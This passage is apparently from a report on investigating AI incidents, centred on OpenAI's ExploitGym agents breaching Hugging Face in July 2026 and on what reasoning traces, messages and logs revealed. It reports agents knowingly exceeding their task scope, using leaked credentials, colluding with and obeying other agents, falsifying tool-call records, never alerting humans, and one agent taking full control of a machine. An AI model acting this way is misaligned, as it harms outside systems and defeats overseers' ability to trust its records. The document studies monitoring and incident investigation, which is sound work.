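- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, or did several copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

Others concern the causes:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
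- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned fixes reliably address the causes?

METR says that to answer these questions, investigators need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the means to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. A more thorough investigation would retrain models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. This resembles the replay test, but changes the training data instead of the note. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation sooner.

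In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's agreement limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, according to Redwood Research, whose staff took part. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned fixes. Anthropic's later agreement with METR goes further. The Straits Times reports that it runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual consent, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced outside assessments by four organisations, including Apollo Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to.

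These restrictions are partly justified because the records contain trade secrets and security details. But a company that chooses the witnesses and documents can steer an investigation away from causes it doesn't want to discuss, and the investigators may never know. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a US federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that the agency should be able to compel documents and testimony, but should open investigations only after clearly defined triggers and keep certain confidential information protected by law. Developers would then have to preserve the records, as aircraft operators must preserve wreckage.

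## What reasoning records showed in the 2026 incidents

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they left three sets of records. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did to its systems. OpenAI had the messages the agents sent to one another and transcripts of their runs, which included the full reasoning traces. Investigators have published findings from all three, so readers can compare how much each record reveals about why the agents attacked.

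### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

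Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. They started looking for ways to cheat, and the attack grew out of that search:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | A stuck agent leaves a request for help in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the agents can reach. Others find it and reply. |
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's test environment on Modal, a cloud provider, and use it to reach the internet more freely. |
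| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posts them for the others. |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's production servers, then run their own commands there. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at once at about 01:30, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Others go further into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out. |

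METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The company disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI suspected its own agents. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Records of actions were enough to link the attack to OpenAI without anyone reading the agents' reasoning.

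### What each record could establish

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The company extracted the actions from logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used and matched them with its own platform logs, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). An open-weight model helped decipher most of the encrypted material. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the resulting timeline "extremely detailed".

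A detailed record of actions can still fail to show why an agent took them. Hugging Face could match some of the actions to evaluation submissions, which suggests that the attacker was working on a test. But on 12 July, an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. It could have been looking for the answers, other agents' attempts or clues to the scoring, and the download would look the same in the log in each case.

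The messages show much more about the agents' goals. METR worked from 1.2 million message-board entries, most of them fragments of files, and identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Anyone who read the board would have seen that they were preoccupied with the scorer. In one message that OpenAI published, an agent warned that the calculated flag "MAY FAIL CAUSAL SCORE".

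However, agents wrote these messages for other agents, often to persuade them. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to try an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but might help the others. When it hesitated, another agent told it to honour the commitment because the result would save "hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A noted that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, then persuaded itself to go ahead. A reviewer with only the message would see the pressure on KAM1196A but not how the agent weighed it.

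The transcripts also include decisions that agents never announced. Agent 49903 had devised a way for agents to send back information about the scorer after they had finished. Minutes before submitting its answer, it removed its own version because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. An investigator who had only the message board might have assumed that the experiment had failed.

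METR needed the transcripts even to understand the messages. Its investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Names on the board were easy to fake or confuse, and on 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Once METR had a nearly complete set of transcripts, it could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

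### What the reasoning showed

METR's main findings about reasoning come from samples of very different sizes:

| Finding | Transcripts examined | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% of agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts | 100 | Agents that joined the attack in the peak hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July |
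| Agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended | 10 to 30 | At random from an early set of about 285 |
| Between 3 and 6 agents considered alerting a human, and none did | About 1,300 | The full set |

The split between 60% and 30% is the least certain of these. An AI analyst assigned each agent a main motive, and METR didn't have time to check the results in detail. The analyst also tagged every motive that an agent expressed:

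| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100), so identifying the main motive often required a judgement about emphasis. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's transcript because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had treated that solution. The claim that nearly all of these agents wanted to know about the scorer is therefore safer than the claim that exactly 60% wanted this most. The agents also joined within a single hour, so they may not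 be typical of those that started or led the attack.

METR found many statements in which agents recognised the attack as out of scope, though it doesn't give a percentage for these agents. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, but with a sample this small, it could easily have missed some. If METR read 30 transcripts, the true share of agents that thought the attack was part of their task could still be almost 10%, and if it read only 10, the share could be about 26%.

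The agents stated their reasons clearly in these records. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using the credentials.

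In one case, an agent found that it could email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent, apparently 38148c, vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). 38148c had earlier found the exposed credentials and then built the first malicious dataset. Its reasoning for the veto shows that it could recognise and respect an ethical limit, so ignorance of such limits is a poor explanation for its part in the attack.

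The finding about alerting humans draws on the most transcripts, because an automated search covered all of them. It found ten candidate cases of agents considering whether to alert someone, and METR judged between three and six to be real, or less than 0.5% of agents. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. An action log would show only that no agent alerted a human. The reasoning suggests that agents hardly ever considered it, so providing a reporting channel might not be enough.

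### Whether to believe the traces

This reasoning can be taken more seriously than usual. The agents put great effort into making their actions look legitimate to the scorer, but METR searched for attempts to manipulate their chains of thought for the same purpose and found none. Many of the agents planned openly in their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it, though METR isn't sure why.

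Other evidence supports one of the reasons the agents gave for cheating, which was that their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

METR couldn't run a replay test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. With access, the investigators could have told some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the flag, and counted how many still joined the attack. If most of them did, the belief about the scorer would be a weaker explanation than the traces suggest.

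After the incident, OpenAI built a related evaluation, which measures how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for Codex, its coding product. This shows that the setup around the model has a large effect, but not which belief or instruction made the difference.

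### Gaps in the transcripts

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock, for instance in the reply from a website, and spaced the steps between two such moments evenly:

time of step k = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two known times and n is the number of steps between them. Suppose an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and 11:00, with 60 steps in between. The formula puts step 15 at 10:15. But if the first step was a command that ran for half an hour, and the other 59 split the remaining time equally, step 15 ended at about 10:37. METR checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls and found it quite accurate in most cases.

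Within a single transcript, the order of the steps generally shows what an agent had read before it acted, even if the times are uncertain. Accurate times matter more when an investigator is trying to work out which of two agents had an idea first, or whether one copied the other.

Some of the text was also missing. Agents ran inside containers (closed-off software environments), which sometimes reset and erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended too early. To measure the loss, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst look for the point where an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but couldn't trace the last one. METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of activity on the board, but recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, the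 true share of messages with a traceable action could be from about 86% to 97%.

Two of the untraced actions were messages that the same agent had sent shortly before a reset. The reset wiped the agent's memory as well as the transcript, so nobody could have learned why it sent the messages by asking it afterwards. In its later reasoning, the agent described seeing messages that it didn't remember sending.

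OpenAI's selection of transcripts mattered even more than the missing fragments. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR and OpenAI traced a sample of messages about the attack, they found that this set contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the earlier set. METR did not discover that some agents had falsified their records until it had this larger set.

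### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. In the worst cases, the record shows one command but the agent ran another. The agents falsified calls to make it look as if they had obtained their flags legitimately. Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test, but better ones would have been harder to detect, and METR can't rule out that it missed some.

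Investigators normally use actions to check reasoning, but here the reasoning sometimes exposed a false action record. After one test, the agent noted that the real output hadn't appeared and concluded that the falsification had worked. A reviewer who had only the tool call and its result might have accepted both as genuine. Independent logs such as Hugging Face's can also expose false entries, but only for actions that reached the logging company's systems.

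OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs for its monitors, or if it meant only that agents failed to edit entries after the fact, which METR also never saw them do. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't ask about the discrepancy. OpenAI should clear this up, because a monitor that reads falsified results can miss what an agent did.

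### Thirty excerpts

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty of them, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. METR put paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the parts whose meaning it was unsure of. It left out one passage, about whether the falsified records would fool the scorer, because it wasn't among the thirty and was too unclear to paraphrase responsibly.

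The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The noted redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

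One passage illustrates what paraphrasing can change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that considered helping another with its task. The agent notes that its own task wouldn't benefit, then adds, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In METR's paraphrase of what is apparently the same passage, the help might free other agents' time, and those agents could then find a generally useful approach.

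The paraphrase is reasonable and much easier to read, but it implies that the agent's help would free someone's time. The original clearly says only that something useful might follow *if* someone had time. The paraphrase also makes a clipped note read like a considered plan. These changes hardly matter here, but similar ones in a passage about intent could affect who gets the blame.

METR's investigators had access to the originals, so their conclusions don't depend on the thirty excerpts. Outside readers have to trust the selection and wording of the excerpts, as well as the AI analysts that found most of the passages. METR describes those analysts' errors at length.

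### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to understand the scorer.

OpenAI's shorter account, published on the same day, is closer to METR's. It also calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so these agents could have passed at any time by submitting the flag.

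The agents may have had the two motives at different stages. The message board's founder first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, after finding a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. METR's sample of 100 comes from two days later, when the agents had had plenty of time to become worried about the scorer. METR's conclusion has clearer support because METR states which transcripts it used, while OpenAI doesn't give a sample for its claim about stolen answers.

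Protecting the answers better would help OpenAI against agents that want to steal them, but it would do little about agents that already have the flag and fear it will be rejected. Those agents needed accurate information about the scoring, or an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI's shorter account lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

OpenAI also examined how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside METR's remit. It searched past reasoning traces, actions and outputs, and found that over one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In some cases, training had rewarded this. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, which its tools didn't allow, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. It was rewarded for completing the task.

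### Would monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI says if its current system for monitoring reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came on 19 July, more than eight days after the breach, when a security tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials.

The timing is plausible. OpenAI dates the first leak of secrets from Hugging Face to 04:38 on 11 July. By then, its monitor would have had several events to work with:

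| Event | Time before the first leak |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 76 hours |
| An agent posts the first message after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory | 61 hours |
| Agents run code in the environment on Modal | 44 hours |

The agents also discussed such things openly in their reasoning, so a model reading it would probably have found something to report.

But OpenAI gives little evidence for the claim. It doesn't describe the test or say how often the monitor raises false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. With 30,000 runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would produce 30 false alarms. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring for the retrospective reviews, using what it had learned from the incident. If the current system benefits from those improvements, it had an advantage that no monitor would have had in July.

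Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the monitor.

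The agents' reasoning may not have been needed to catch the attack. OpenAI tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Reasoning might have given an earlier warning, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison. Any such advantage may be smaller for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI considers harder to monitor.

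### Two other cases

Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and METR cites as an example a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Records of actions can show that agents opened such a channel, but not how they understood the messages they found there. In the OpenAI case, METR notes that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and a researcher suggested that training in teamwork could explain this. An agent that mistakes another agent's message for an order needs a different remedy from one that knows the message has no authority and follows it anyway.

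Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure covered the three incidents found in its first search, which missed the Claude Opus 4.6 attack. Like METR's first 285 transcripts, the set Anthropic searched lacked evidence that closer reading could not have recovered.

In the Opus 4.6 case, the reasoning showed that the model had suspected the target might belong to an outsider, though its later answers gave no sign of this. The question for Anthropic is therefore why the model dropped the idea.

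### What a summary would have kept

Investigators in the Hugging Face case worked from full traces, and neither METR nor OpenAI compared them with summaries of the same runs. Judging by how summarisers usually fail, some of the findings would have survived much better than others:

| In the trace | In a summary |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to know how the scorer works | Probably kept, because it comes up repeatedly and explains the next action |
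| The agent recognises that the attack is out of scope | Easily lost if the agent dismissed it in a sentence |
| The agent briefly considers alerting a human | Usually lost |
| The agent knows that a tool result is false | Kept only if the summariser sees why it matters |

Take the agent that admitted the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A summariser might write:

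> The agent concluded that its assigned task could not be completed and continued working with other agents to learn how the evaluation works.

That sentence is true, but it omits that the agent knew it was acting outside its task. A reviewer who read only the summary could mistake the attack for a misunderstanding about permission. The full trace points to misalignment, because the agent went ahead despite knowing it was outside its task.

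Summaries are most likely to omit rare thoughts. Suppose a summary has a 20% chance of mentioning an agent's passing idea of alerting a human. If three agents had the idea, there is a 51% chance that none of their summaries would mention it (0.8³), and if six did, a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Investigators might then report that no agent had thought of it. In OpenAI's own products, the summariser also removes harmful content, and much of this reasoning was about breaking into computers, so the summaries could omit even more.

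Summaries could still have saved the investigators a lot of time. A short statement of each agent's goal at each stage would have helped METR pick the passages worth reading in full. But METR would have needed the traces to find out what the agents had considered and dismissed.
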